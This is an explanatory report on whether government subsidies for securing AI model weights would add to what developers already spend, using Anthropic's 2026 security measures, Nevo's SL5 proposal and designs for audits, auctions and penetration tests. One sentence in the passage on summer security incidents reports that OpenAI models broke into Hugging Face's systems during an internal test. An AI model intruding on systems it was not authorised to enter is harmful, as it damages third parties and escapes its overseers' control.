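A Mexican programme shows how to estimate additionality without asking recipients about their intentions. From 2009 to 2012, the government subsidised households that replaced an old refrigerator or air conditioner with an efficient one. The size of the subsidy depended on the household's past electricity use and jumped at fixed thresholds. Households just above and just below a threshold were nearly identical but received different offers.

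Boomhower and Davis (2014), in *A credible approach for measuring inframarginal participation in energy efficiency programs*, used regression discontinuity to compare participation at different subsidy levels. In an earlier draft, they report that when the subsidy for an air conditioner rose from $110 to $170, the number of participants rose by only 21%. So of every 121 households that took the larger subsidy, 100 would have accepted the smaller one.

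Each extra household cost about $456, because the government also had to pay $60 more to each of the 100 households that would have taken part anyway. Paying 100 households $110 each costs $11,000, while paying 121 households $170 each costs $20,570, so attracting the 21 extra households cost another $9,570.

Every household near the threshold was offered some subsidy, so the comparison does not directly show what would happen with none. If participation fell in a straight line as the subsidy shrank to zero, about half of the households that took the $170 would have bought the appliance without it. Boomhower and Davis also estimate that about half of participants needed no subsidy. That estimate is less certain than the 21% because it requires an assumption about subsidies smaller than any the programme offered.

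A security agency could vary its grants in the same way, for example by paying 50% of the cost to firms with fewer than 50 employees and 30% to slightly larger ones. This would work only if there were many applicants near the threshold and firms could not adjust their headcount to get the higher rate. Households in Mexico could not make that kind of adjustment because they had used the electricity before the programme began.

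### What an auditor can check

The rules differ in how far they depend on records and how far on the recipient's account of itself:

| Rule | What an auditor can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Supplanting ban | Budget cuts, vacancies, staff moved onto the grant | What the recipient would have budgeted |
| Maintenance of effort | Spending in two earlier years | Whether spending would have risen or fallen |
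| Matching requirement | Whether the recipient paid its share | Whether it would have spent that money anyway |
| Payment above a base | Spending in the current and base years | Whether the base equals the counterfactual |
| Application before work starts | Dates of the application and first contract | Whether the company had already decided |
| Tests of need (Britain, CHIPS, UN offsets) | Arithmetic, legal duties, earlier internal papers | Forecasts and plans without the subsidy |

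Maintenance of effort, matching, payment above a base and application deadlines rely mainly on facts, but those facts do not show what the recipient would have done without the subsidy. A recipient can therefore comply honestly and still use the subsidy to replace its own money. Tests of need address what would have happened directly, but they rely largely on the applicant's account of its intentions. A supplanting ban also addresses this directly on paper, but auditors enforce it by looking for budget cuts and unfilled posts.

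The most useful evidence of an applicant's intentions comes from sources that the applicant did not prepare for the application. A budget that the applicant's board approved before the government announced the subsidy is harder to slant than a forecast written for officials. Applicants have even less influence over how similar organisations behave without a subsidy, and researchers used this kind of evidence to identify the Indian wind farms that would probably have been built anyway.

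## Would a subsidy for protecting AI model weights add to what developers spend?

Nobody has measured how an AI developer's security spending changes when a government pays part of the cost. The likely effect has to be inferred from what developers do at their own expense, what the law requires and what they gain from better protection. The most evidence is available for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it disclosed a good deal about itself before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

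### What developers do at their own expense

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes him as saying the delay was to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security fell short (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

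Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own.

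A subsidy for security staff could easily have paid for transfers that Anthropic made without one. Suppose 100 transferred employees each cost $1 million a year, and a government offers to pay half the cost of security staff. If all 100 qualify, Anthropic can claim $50 million a year. Even if all 100 really do security work, the additionality ratio is 0, because the subsidy adds nothing to what Anthropic spends on security.

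Anthropic's decisions are only a rough guide to what developers would spend on protecting weights. Some of the transferred staff work on alignment, and Mathur does not say how many deal with theft. Anthropic also presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, so its rivals might do less.

The summer's security incidents showed that developers would give up training time under pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training, and that OpenAI had done so for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. In those cases the models did the breaking in and nobody stole weights, so the pauses are weak evidence of what the companies would pay to prevent theft. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares, which gave them a commercial reason to look careful.

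Espionage has given developers a more direct reason to spend. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence services to watch for threats among its staff, and Meta kept its most advanced research group in a building that other employees could not enter. Prosecutors allege that in September an OpenAI engineer hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*.

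Developers' written commitments are a less reliable guide to their behaviour, because a company can rewrite its own policy. In 2025 Anthropic described a policy of not training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections, including protections against theft of the weights. NBC Miami reported that, under this policy, Anthropic would add new security measures before releasing a model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons. Security spending under such a policy depends on how capable the models become, so last year's budget would be a poor estimate of next year's.

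OpenAI made no concrete security commitments in the framework it published in 2025, according to the security researcher Sella Nevo. The Financial Times later reported, citing two unnamed people, that by December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Reuters could not verify the claim, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If it is right, OpenAI did much more than it had promised, and an official who used its published commitments as the baseline would have credited a subsidy with security that OpenAI would have bought anyway.

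Security budgets would be better evidence, but they are hard to find. The Indian Express article *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but gives no separate figure for security. Even a separate figure would not include the cost of delaying a model, which may be the most expensive security measure Anthropic took that year.

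### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can sign the accompanying code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories commit to stating which attackers their defences should stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish.

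These laws overlap most with the lower half of RAND's scale. They give developers a reason to defend against criminals and disloyal employees, but neither explicitly requires a company to be able to withstand the best intelligence agencies. American defence contracts typically require a supplier to protect sensitive government information, but that would not normally include the weights of a commercial model.

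A subsidy for these duties would add little to developers' spending, but the word "adequate" is vague enough that a developer and a regulator may disagree about whether a particular measure is compulsory.

### Whether developers can afford more

In theory, a grant adds most to spending when the recipient cannot raise the money for a project that would pay for itself. Anthropic is not in that position. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion and its operating loss was only $693 million. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss came from a non-cash accounting charge.

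Anthropic has other uses for its $131 billion in cash, however. The Indian Express reports that the company has promised three suppliers a minimum of about $269 billion for computing: $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. A secure facility that cost $30 billion would use 23% of Anthropic's cash and leave less for those commitments. Anthropic could finance such a facility, but it might prefer to spend the money on computing power.

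These figures describe one company. A smaller developer with valuable weights and little cash might respond much more strongly to a subsidy, as small firms seem to do with R&D subsidies.

### Which protections a subsidy would add

Protections differ in how much of their benefit goes to the developer that pays for them. The ratios in this table are inferences from that difference and from the evidence on other subsidies:

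| Protection | Who benefits, and who would pay without a subsidy | Likely ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that protect the developer's own business | Mostly the developer, which already pays | Near 0 |
| Measures that slow research | The developer and outsiders, but a lone adopter loses ground to rivals | Low, unless the payment covers the delay |
| Shared research | Every developer, so each may wait for others | Around 1 or higher |
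| Facilities built to withstand leading states | Largely the country as a whole | High for the extra cost of security, low for the rest |

A developer has strong reasons to pay for controls that protect its own business, such as access controls, staff vetting, software repairs and monitoring of insiders, because a competitor with stolen weights could sell the same service without having paid for the training. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the company warned investors about theft by states, by employees and by people who get jobs under false identities. A subsidy for these controls would therefore mostly change who pays for them, though it could bring some of the work forward.

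Some protections burden developers more through lost time than through spending on equipment. Researchers work more slowly if only a few people can access the weights or if experiments have to run inside a restricted cluster. In a gap analysis of data centre standards, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out that monitoring methods that work in ordinary offices may be infeasible at the volume of data that AI systems move. It adds that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an attack.

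A grant for equipment does not cover the revenue a developer loses if tighter security delays a model. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. If a delay cost the company 1% of that, it would lose $168 million.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two rival developers are each considering a measure that costs $50 million and is worth $100 million to the developer in avoided theft. If only one adopts it, customers move $300 million of business to the other. Compared with a world in which neither adopts:

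| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts | +$50m | −$250m |
| Developer does not adopt | +$300m | $0 |

Each developer is $250 million better off without the measure, whatever its rival does, so a government would have to pay each a little over $250 million to adopt it. The government would spend about $500 million to get $100 million of security measures, a ratio of 0.2, although neither developer would have adopted the measure otherwise. Most of the money would compensate the two companies for business they could have won from each other. A rule requiring both to adopt the measure would leave each $50 million better off and cost the government almost nothing, unless a third developer outside the rule took their customers.

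A subsidy could add to spending on shared research, such as work on tamper-resistant chips or on methods for proving that software has no exploitable flaws. Suppose a tamper-resistant component costs $300 million to develop and is worth $80 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $400 million, but none would pay for it alone. A grant of just over $220 million to one developer would make the project worthwhile for that developer, and the ratio of total added spending to the grant would be about 1.36.

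If the five developers shared the cost, each would pay $60 million for a benefit of $80 million, and a subsidy would add nothing. Antitrust law may discourage them from agreeing to share it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the leading AI companies are asking Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft. An exemption could achieve part of what a research subsidy would, at little public cost, although each company would still prefer to let the others pay.

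Suppliers may also develop the component to sell it. At a July 2026 workshop on data centre security held by NIST (2026), the American standards agency, speakers from Qualcomm and Hewlett Packard Enterprise presented work on protecting data while a chip processes it. Public money is more likely to be additional when it funds research that no supplier can easily sell, such as methods for testing whether a defence works.

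The gap between the developer's benefit and the country's is probably widest for facilities built to withstand attacks by leading states. Some of the features they need are rare in commercial buildings. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, except at classified sites, data centre standards seldom recommend enough protection against spies who read the signals that equipment leaks. These facilities are the most expensive part of the best-known proposal for public support.

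### Nevo's proposal

Nevo was among the authors of RAND's report on securing model weights. In 2025 the Institute for Progress published his plan for a federal programme, whose arguments about externalities and competition were described earlier. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wants the United States to develop the means to reach SL5 within two or three years, even if developers do not use all of them at once. He calls this "optionality". The plan covers five areas:

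- **Software.** Defence and intelligence agencies would share their methods for finding flaws with AI companies, and the defence research agency DARPA would fund ways to rewrite insecure code and prove that software behaves correctly.
- **Hardware.** The government would pay for research on tamper-resistant components and release some of its own protective technology to industry.
- **Staff.** Federal agencies would develop vetting for people with access to sensitive systems.
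- **Facilities.** The government would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, build small pilots that run models but do not train them, and then build full-scale sites.
- **Operations.** The National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter to test them, and the intelligence services would share warnings.

Nevo writes that a highly secure data centre "is unlikely to happen without US government support". He estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and partner with private companies to run them, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

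Much of this is not a subsidy to developers in the usual sense. Developers cannot buy the services of Cyber Command's attack teams or the CIA's knowledge of foreign spies, so providing these would not directly replace private spending. Research funding would go partly to universities and hardware companies. The ratio for these parts could be around 1 or higher, unless developers cut back on commercial testing.

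Secure data centres raise a different problem, because most of what they contain is also in an ordinary one. Suppose a developer plans to spend $24 billion on an ordinary data centre, and a secure version would cost $30 billion. If the government builds the secure one and the developer uses it and cancels its own, total spending rises by only $6 billion, a ratio of 0.2 to what the government spent. If the government instead pays the developer $6 billion to build the secure version, total spending rises by the same amount and the ratio is 1. If the extra security is worth $2 billion to the developer, a grant of a little over $4 billion would be enough, and the ratio would be almost 1.5.

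This risk is real because developers are buying so much computing power anyway. Anthropic's computing agreements could total $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express. Government ownership would make more sense for capacity that no developer plans to build. Nevo's pilots partly fit this description, since they would serve government clients and provide an emergency place to keep a model found to be dangerous after training.

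If the government develops an excellent secure chip but no developer installs it, the extra spending protects nothing. Nevo leaves open whether the government should require, reward or merely permit the use of the new tools.

### Have later events borne him out?

Nevo's claim about data centres is a forecast of what the market would do without help. He supports it with general arguments about incentives and with the weak commitments companies had published by 2025, but he does not estimate what a secure facility would be worth to its owner.

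The developers' later behaviour counts against the strongest version of the argument about competition. Anthropic delayed a model on its own, in an industry where, as Amodei pointed out, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic had warned investors in the prospectus that stronger safeguards could delay new models and hurt its competitive position, so it knowingly accepted that risk. It may have expected better protection of its own secrets to make up for any harm.

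After six weeks, and with a set of restricted clusters, the company was still a long way from SL5. Mathur's report does not give a security level for the clusters, but the Financial Times put the company at or just below SL3 a few days after the announcement. If that is accurate, the leading developers had made real progress against criminals and insiders by the end of 2026, but had not shown that they could resist a major intelligence agency's standard operations, let alone its best ones.

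The SL5 Task Force is some evidence that industry takes the highest security level seriously. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025), one of its leaders, described a group of about 40 people from across the industry who wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it now has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers.

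Taking part in a working group costs a company very little compared with a facility. According to the group's draft standard, some of its requirements imitate government capabilities that private methods may not match, and government involvement may ultimately be necessary. This supports a narrower version of Nevo's claim, that developers need the state's help with vetting, intelligence and testing, but it does not show that they need the state's money.

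A rough calculation shows how uncertain the claim about money is. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion before its listing. Suppose the extra security in the earlier example costs $6 billion and lasts five years, or $1.2 billion a year. If it cuts the yearly chance of a theft by ten percentage points, it pays for itself when a theft would cost the owners at least $12 billion, or 0.8% of the company's value. A loss that large is easy to imagine if a rival sells the stolen model, but much harder to imagine if a foreign intelligence agency uses it in secret. The calculation also leaves out the cost of slower research, which could exceed the cost of the building.

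Nevo may be right that no developer will build an SL5 facility without help, but the only evidence so far is that none is known to have built one. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible, so the lack of such a facility two years later does not show that money is the obstacle.

### The case for making developers pay

Critics of a subsidy can argue that if Anthropic has $131 billion, taxpayers have little reason to pay for its security. Defenders can reply that even a rich company, when it decides how much to spend on security, leaves out the harm a theft would do to everyone else. That is a reason the government might need to intervene, but it doesn't justify a grant in particular, since a requirement would also change the company's decision and would leave the cost with the company and its customers.

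Liability is one alternative. Anthropic already warns in its prospectus that people could sue over harm its models cause. If courts made developers pay for damage done with stolen weights, developers would have to consider that damage when they set their security budgets. But RAND found that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undetected for years, and it would be hard to prove that a particular attack used a particular stolen model. If a theft would cause $50 billion of harm to outsiders, and a court would hold the developer responsible in one case out of ten, the developer would count only $5 billion of it. Liability should work better for thefts by criminals who quickly put the model to visible use than for thefts by states.

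A mandate does not depend on detecting the theft. Amodei himself has called for a law that would require developers to assess security risks before they begin training a new frontier model, and would let regulators block training if the risks were unacceptable. Such a rule would also bind both rivals in the earlier example, who would both accept a measure that neither would adopt alone. The difficulty is that foreign competitors could catch up if the rule delayed American developers. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A six-week delay would therefore use up only part of that lead, while a year's delay could use up all of it.

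Two practical objections to mandates are stronger. First, a government cannot sensibly require a level of security that nobody knows how to achieve. If it had required SL5 in 2026, it would in effect have banned frontier training. Second, the necessary law may not pass. Mint reports that President Trump rejected calls for AI regulation in his speech to the United Nations in September 2026. A subsidy that is worse than a mandate in theory may still be better than nothing, provided it pays for protection developers would otherwise leave out.

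The two approaches can also work in sequence. The government could first fund research and pilot facilities, which the market undersupplies and where private spending is lowest. Once the technology works, the government could require developers to adopt it and pay for their own buildings and staff.

Governments can also offer benefits other than money. In a separate essay on special zones for AI data centres, IFP proposed a partnership with industry on AI security alongside faster permits and easier financing for energy projects. A developer that values an early permit more than the cost of better security would accept that exchange. Faster permits would still harm the public if they meant weaker scrutiny, but the government would not be paying for security that the developer had already budgeted for.

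### Could the prospect of a subsidy delay private spending?

A developer that expects a subsidy next year has a reason to delay its own spending. Suppose it is about to build a $1 billion secure facility when a legislature starts to debate a law that would subsidise 40% of the cost of any facility begun after it takes effect. Waiting a year would save the developer $400 million if the law passes, but would add $100 million to its expected losses from theft whether or not it passes. The developer should wait if it thinks the law has a better than 25% chance of passing.

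Whether or not the law passes, the country loses a year of protection. If it passes, the government pays $400 million for a facility that the developer would have built anyway, so the ratio over the whole period is 0. If it fails, the government spends nothing but has still made the weights less secure. Evaluators who started when the programme opened would miss the loss, because they would take the absence of a facility as evidence that the developer had no plans to build one.

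There is no direct evidence that this has happened with model weights. Anthropic tightened its security in 2026 although Nevo's proposal had been public since the previous year. But a think tank's essay gives a company little reason to wait, and a funded bill close to passing would give it much more. Fear of theft makes waiting less attractive. After a year of spies and security incidents, a developer might think that a year without the facility would cost it far more than $100 million. If it put that cost at $400 million or more, it would build at once even if it were certain of the subsidy.

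The risk that developers will delay work while they wait for a subsidy should be greatest for large projects that are easy to postpone, including the facilities where a subsidy otherwise looks most useful. The risk is smaller for research that no developer was going to fund. A government can reduce it by announcing early that work begun before the law passes will still qualify, but the subsidy would then also cover projects that developers had already decided to build.

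### Does any government already run such a subsidy?

It is unclear whether any government now pays developers specifically to protect model weights. Such payments could be classified or part of a larger defence contract, so a lack of public announcements would be weak evidence that none exist.

The clearest examples of American support are in kind, mainly guidance. NIST has published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, and its July 2026 workshop included sessions on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such guidance costs the public little and can replace some private spending, because each developer no longer has to work out its own standard. It could also increase spending if customers or insurers begin to require developers to meet the standard.

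## How could additionality be tested and enforced in a subsidy for AI weight protection?

Mello compared more than 4,000 cities on either side of a cutoff to find out what American police grants added. A subsidy for protecting model weights might have five recipients, and they would differ greatly in size, wealth and attitude to risk, so officials could learn almost nothing about them from the methods that worked for cities and small firms.

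### Why five recipients are too few

Suppose each of five developers receives $50 million, and officials have an honest forecast of what each would have spent on security without it. Total security spending turns out to be below the forecast at two developers, by $60 million and $10 million, and above it at the other three, by $40 million, $90 million and $190 million. The average increase is $50 million, so the estimated additionality ratio, the extra security spending per subsidy dollar, is 1. Because there are only five firms and their results vary so much, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 3.4. Even if every developer had spent another $50 million, raising the ratio to 2, the interval would still include zero.

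Choosing recipients by lottery would not solve the problem. There are ten ways to pick three developers out of five, so even if the subsidy did nothing, the lottery would pick the three whose budgets were growing fastest one time in ten. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in twenty, so with five developers no effect would be large enough to meet the standard.

The developers also face the same threats and read the same news. When prosecutors charge a spy at one company, all five may raise their security budgets within weeks. An evaluator who compared spending before and after the grant would then attribute the effect of the news to the grant. Adding a sixth or seventh developer to the comparison would not help, because they would have reacted to the same event.

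### Why last year's budget is the wrong baseline

A fast-growing firm can collect a large subsidy for carrying out its existing plans. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on security this year and has already decided to spend $200 million next year. The government offers to pay half of any spending above this year's level, up to $50 million. The developer follows its plan and collects the $50 million. The ratio of added spending to subsidy is 0, but an auditor who compared the two years would count the whole $100 million increase as added and calculate a ratio of 2.

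Without the cap, the offer would also halve the price of any security beyond the plan. If the developer bought another $20 million of security as a result, the government would pay $60 million in total, and the ratio of additional security to government spending would be 0.33.

Officials could instead tie the baseline to something that grows with the firm, such as its spending on computing. If computing spending grew by 60%, the baseline would rise to $160 million, and the developer would still receive $20 million for what it already planned. If computing spending grew by 150%, the baseline would rise to $250 million. The developer would have to spend $50 million more than it had planned before the government paid anything, and it might ignore the offer.

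### What the developer planned before it heard of the subsidy

Published proposals concentrate on what the government should fund. Nevo's plan for IFP contains no test of what developers would do without the money. In its recommendation on model weights, an August 2026 IFP report calls for agreed security guidelines and a prototype cluster in a government facility, but not for such a test. Officials who wanted one would have to adapt it from another field, and no government seems to have tried this with AI developers.

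Officials could adapt the European Commission's practice of reading a company's internal papers. They would need the security budget, hiring plan and construction contracts that the developer approved before the government announced the subsidy. A contract for a new data centre is especially useful because it shows which protective features the developer had already ordered.

Once the programme is public, a developer can approve a low budget and raise it after the award, or record a planned security project as general engineering. Officials can reduce this problem by accepting only documents written before the announcement and checking them against what the developer told its lenders, insurers and suppliers. Mitch and colleagues sketch a regulatory scheme for AI developers in which staff could confidentially report falsified filings, and a report could trigger an inspection. A similar channel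 in a subsidy programme would let an engineer report that a supposedly new project had been on the schedule for months.

A security budget soon goes out of date, even if the developer prepared it honestly. Suppose the board approved $200 million in January and would have added $60 million after a spying case in June, with or without a subsidy. A 50% subsidy on everything above $200 million would then pay the developer $30 million toward spending it would have done anyway. A newer budget would be more accurate but easier to slant. A government could get budgets that are both recent and hard to slant by asking developers to deposit them with an auditor every quarter, starting well before it offers any money.

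### Paying only for the gap

An independent assessor could also compare a developer's defences with a target such as SL4, the second-highest of RAND's security levels. The government would then pay only for missing controls that the developer had not already promised to install and that the law did not require.

Suppose reaching SL4 costs a developer $400 million. It already has $180 million of the necessary controls, and its promises and legal duties cover another $90 million. That leaves $130 million, of which the government pays half, or $65 million. If the developer would have bought $50 million of those controls anyway, the subsidy adds $80 million of controls, or $1.23 per dollar of subsidy. If the government had instead paid half the cost of everything not yet installed, it would have spent $110 million to add the same $80 million, or $0.73 per dollar.

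The assessor needs a suitable standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. A draft NIST guideline is more specific, analysing the threats and security gaps that distinguish AI data centres from other high-performance computing systems, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary. An assessor could use the guideline to decide what to look for, but not to establish what a particular developer has already done.

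This approach rewards developers that promise little. A developer with a vague security policy has a larger gap on paper than a rival that made detailed commitments, and a developer could also widen its gap by withdrawing a commitment before applying. Officials should therefore use the commitments in force on a date before the subsidy was announced, and exclude any control that comparable developers already buy without a subsidy. They could also ask regulators which controls are compulsory in the regulators' view. The government should appoint the assessor, because a developer could choose one who would exaggerate the gap.

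### Asking developers to bid

Auctioning the subsidy seems to avoid the need to know a developer's plans. The government describes the protection it wants and pays whoever asks for the smallest subsidy. *Asymmetric information and contract design for payments for environmental services* (2008) compares three ways to limit overpayment: holding auctions, gathering information about costs, and offering a choice of contracts.

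The best evidence on whether bidding selects recipients who would not act without the money comes from American farmland. The Conservation Reserve Program uses auctions to choose landowners and pays them $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion a year to take cropland out of production, usually for ten years. *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets* (Aspelund and Russo, 2024) used satellite data to compare land use among bidders who scored just above and just below the cutoff for winning. Three out of four marginal winners would have left the land uncropped without a contract. Landowners who would have conserved anyway also tended to bid less, because they gave up little by taking part.

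An auction for subsidies to build secure facilities could fund a developer that would have built one anyway. Suppose one developer already plans to build a facility and asks for $20 million, while another would build one only with $150 million. If the auction considers price alone, the first developer wins.

The remedy is to score each bid on expected additionality as well as price. If the facility is worth $400 million to the country and officials see a 90% chance that the low bidder would build it anyway, paying that bidder a $20 million subsidy brings an expected benefit of $40 million, or $20 million after the subsidy. If they see only a 10% chance that the other developer would build without a subsidy, paying it $150 million brings an expected benefit of $360 million, or $210 million after the subsidy, so the government should choose the higher bid.

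Aspelund and Russo estimate that scoring bids in this way would add $284 million per auction to the farmland programme's net benefit, which is currently $126 million. But they could see what rejected bidders did with their land, and they found soil productivity helped to predict who would conserve without a subsidy. Officials have no comparable record for secure AI facilities, so they would have to estimate the probabilities from board papers and gap assessments.

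Because there may be only two or three bidders, the government could also set a maximum price, be willing to reject every bid, and let cloud companies and data centre operators bid as well.

### Paying for results

Payment could depend on whether the weights have become harder to steal, which someone other than the developer would need to verify. Mitch and colleagues found that American regulators who relied on firms' own statements were often misinformed. When the health department began auditing health care organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Defence contractors had been allowed to certify themselves, but a 2019 audit found that they did not consistently use required controls such as multifactor authentication. Automated checks can also fail. Some tools for scanning payment-card systems missed known weaknesses, and firms with serious flaws received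 certificates.

Government penetration tests, in which experts try to break in, are harder to cheat on. In Nevo's plan for IFP, the testers would also use insiders' login details to see whether the defences could stop a rogue employee. Mitch and colleagues describe a government team that spent eight months testing an American federal agency, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three months.

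Passing a single test is still weak evidence of good protection. Suppose testers break into a poorly protected developer half the time and a well-protected one a fifth of the time. If payment requires four passes in a row, and the tests are independent, the poorly protected developer qualifies only 6% of the time, but the well-protected one qualifies only 41% of the time, even though it deserves the payment. Paying something for each pass would reduce the risk of a well-protected developer getting nothing, though weak developers would collect more than under the four-pass rule.

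Passing a security test does not show additionality, because the developer might have passed without the subsidy. Officials need a test from before the programme so that they can pay for improvement rather than for a pass. This gives developers a reason to leave flaws unfixed until after the first test. To discourage this, officials could compare the result with tests the developer had commissioned itself, and refuse to pay for fixing flaws it already knew about. A developer could also secure one site for the testers and keep a second, less protected copy of the weights elsewhere, so the testers should choose the target and the date.

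Testers are scarce. Testing five developers every quarter would mean 20 tests a year, and if each took eight months, the work would occupy more than 13 teams full time. Mitch and colleagues report staff shortages in government teams and cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in 2025. Developers may also refuse access because they fear exposing trade secrets or attracting more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which testers work openly with the developer's defenders. That could build trust, but officials should not base payments on a test that the defenders helped to run.

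Penalties have to be large enough to matter to a rich company. In the illustrative scheme by Mitch and colleagues, a developer has 30 to 90 days to fix a problem before fines begin, and fines for moderate violations range from $100,000 to $500,000. The largest of these fines is 1% of a $50 million subsidy. Withholding half of that subsidy until the developer passes its tests would put $25 million at risk. A small developer might need more of the money in advance to finance the work.

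### Staggering the subsidy across sites

Five developers may have dozens of sites between them. If the government cannot equip every site at once, it could decide the order by lottery and compare the sites it equips this year with those that must wait. It would need a list of similar sites and records of what each developer spends on each one.

Developers can mislead evaluators by moving money between sites. For example, a developer might plan to spend $10 million this year at each of two sites. If the government pays $10 million for one site and promises the same for the other next year, the developer can spend nothing of its own at either. Comparing the sites would then suggest a ratio of 1, because spending is $10 million at the subsidized site and zero at the other. In fact, total spending this year has fallen from the planned $20 million to $10 million, a ratio of −1. Over both years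 the ratio is 0, because the government has paid for everything the developer had planned.

Keeping the order secret would make this harder, and tracking the company's total security spending would reveal much of it. Even so, a lottery among sites would mainly show whether the subsidised controls work, because each company sets its security budget centrally. Forty sites belonging to five developers would provide only five budgets to study.

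The lottery could also leave the weights exposed, since a thief will target the least protected copy. Officials should use it only for sites that hold different models, or for controls that are useful on their own. For example, one developer could start with staff vetting and another with tamper-resistant hardware.

### Funding research and prototypes for everyone

Officials need to know less about any one company's plans when they fund shared research, because they only have to check whether a developer or supplier is already doing the work. The Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, has proposed a research consortium and flexible federal funding for AI assurance and security. Nevo's plan for IFP would support new hardware until it reaches a stage between laboratory research and commercial use.

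A company could hide a current project and let the public pay for it, or steer the research towards a product that only it can use. Officials could ask each company for a confidential list of current projects and require it to repay the subsidy if it had left one out. They could also make the results available to all developers on equal terms, which would make the programme less attractive to a company seeking a private advantage.

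RAND estimates that a prototype facility would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million in a larger version, according to IFP's August 2026 report. Either version would cost a small fraction of what the full-scale facilities in Nevo's plan would cost.

Research may no longer be the main obstacle to such a prototype. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that SL5 facilities for running trained models can be built today with proven technology. They would have fixed software and limited outside connections, which makes them unsuitable for most commercial work. If the government published a detailed design and no developer built such a facility within two years, officials would have some evidence that developers would not build one without help, but they would have lost two years.

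### Repayment if everyone adopts the control

A security control that looks exceptional today may be routine in three years. If most comparable companies adopt it in that time without a subsidy, the recipient would probably have done so too, and the subsidy will have bought only earlier protection. The government could then ask for some of the money back. To identify these cases, it would need to survey each year what comparable companies install at their own expense.

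This rule could discourage applications from developers that do not need the subsidy. Suppose a $60 million grant must be repaid in full if the control becomes standard within three years. A developer that sees a 90% chance of this expects to keep only $6 million on average, and may decide the application isn't worth the paperwork. One that sees a 20% chance expects to keep $48 million.

If recipients must repay the subsidy once the control becomes standard, they may try to stop that from happening, for example by keeping their experience to themselves or lobbying against a law that would require the control. The subsidy might also have caused the wider adoption by showing that the control works, and repayment would then penalise recipients for the subsidy's success. Officials could require recipients to share what they learn and exempt them from repayment when a new law makes the control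 compulsory. They could also let recipients keep part of the grant for each year they had the control before it became standard. If all the leading developers receive the subsidy, there are no unsubsidised rivals to survey, and officials would have to look at cloud providers or other technology companies instead.

### Secrecy

The records that would show additionality would also help a thief, because a gap assessment lists what a developer lacks and a failed penetration test shows a way in. Regulators in other industries can publish more. Mitch and colleagues report that the US health department, for example, lists large breaches of patient records on a public website. Even so, they found too little public data on firms' security to determine which kind of regime works best.

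Their sketch of an AI regulator includes a yearly report on common weaknesses that does not name developers. With five developers, leaving out the names offers little protection, because anyone who follows the industry may be able to guess which one lacks a secure building. The regulator could also name developers that break the rules and describe the violation. For model weights, it would be safer to publish this only after the developer had fixed the fault.

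An auditor with a security clearance could examine the full records and report to a legislative committee. Before the first payment, the auditor and the agency should agree in writing how they will calculate additionality, so that neither can later choose a method that makes the results look better. The public could see total spending and the estimated additionality ratio immediately, and the details after the developer has replaced the security controls. Some mistakes would still go unnoticed, because few people could check a classified evaluation.

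### The cost of waiting

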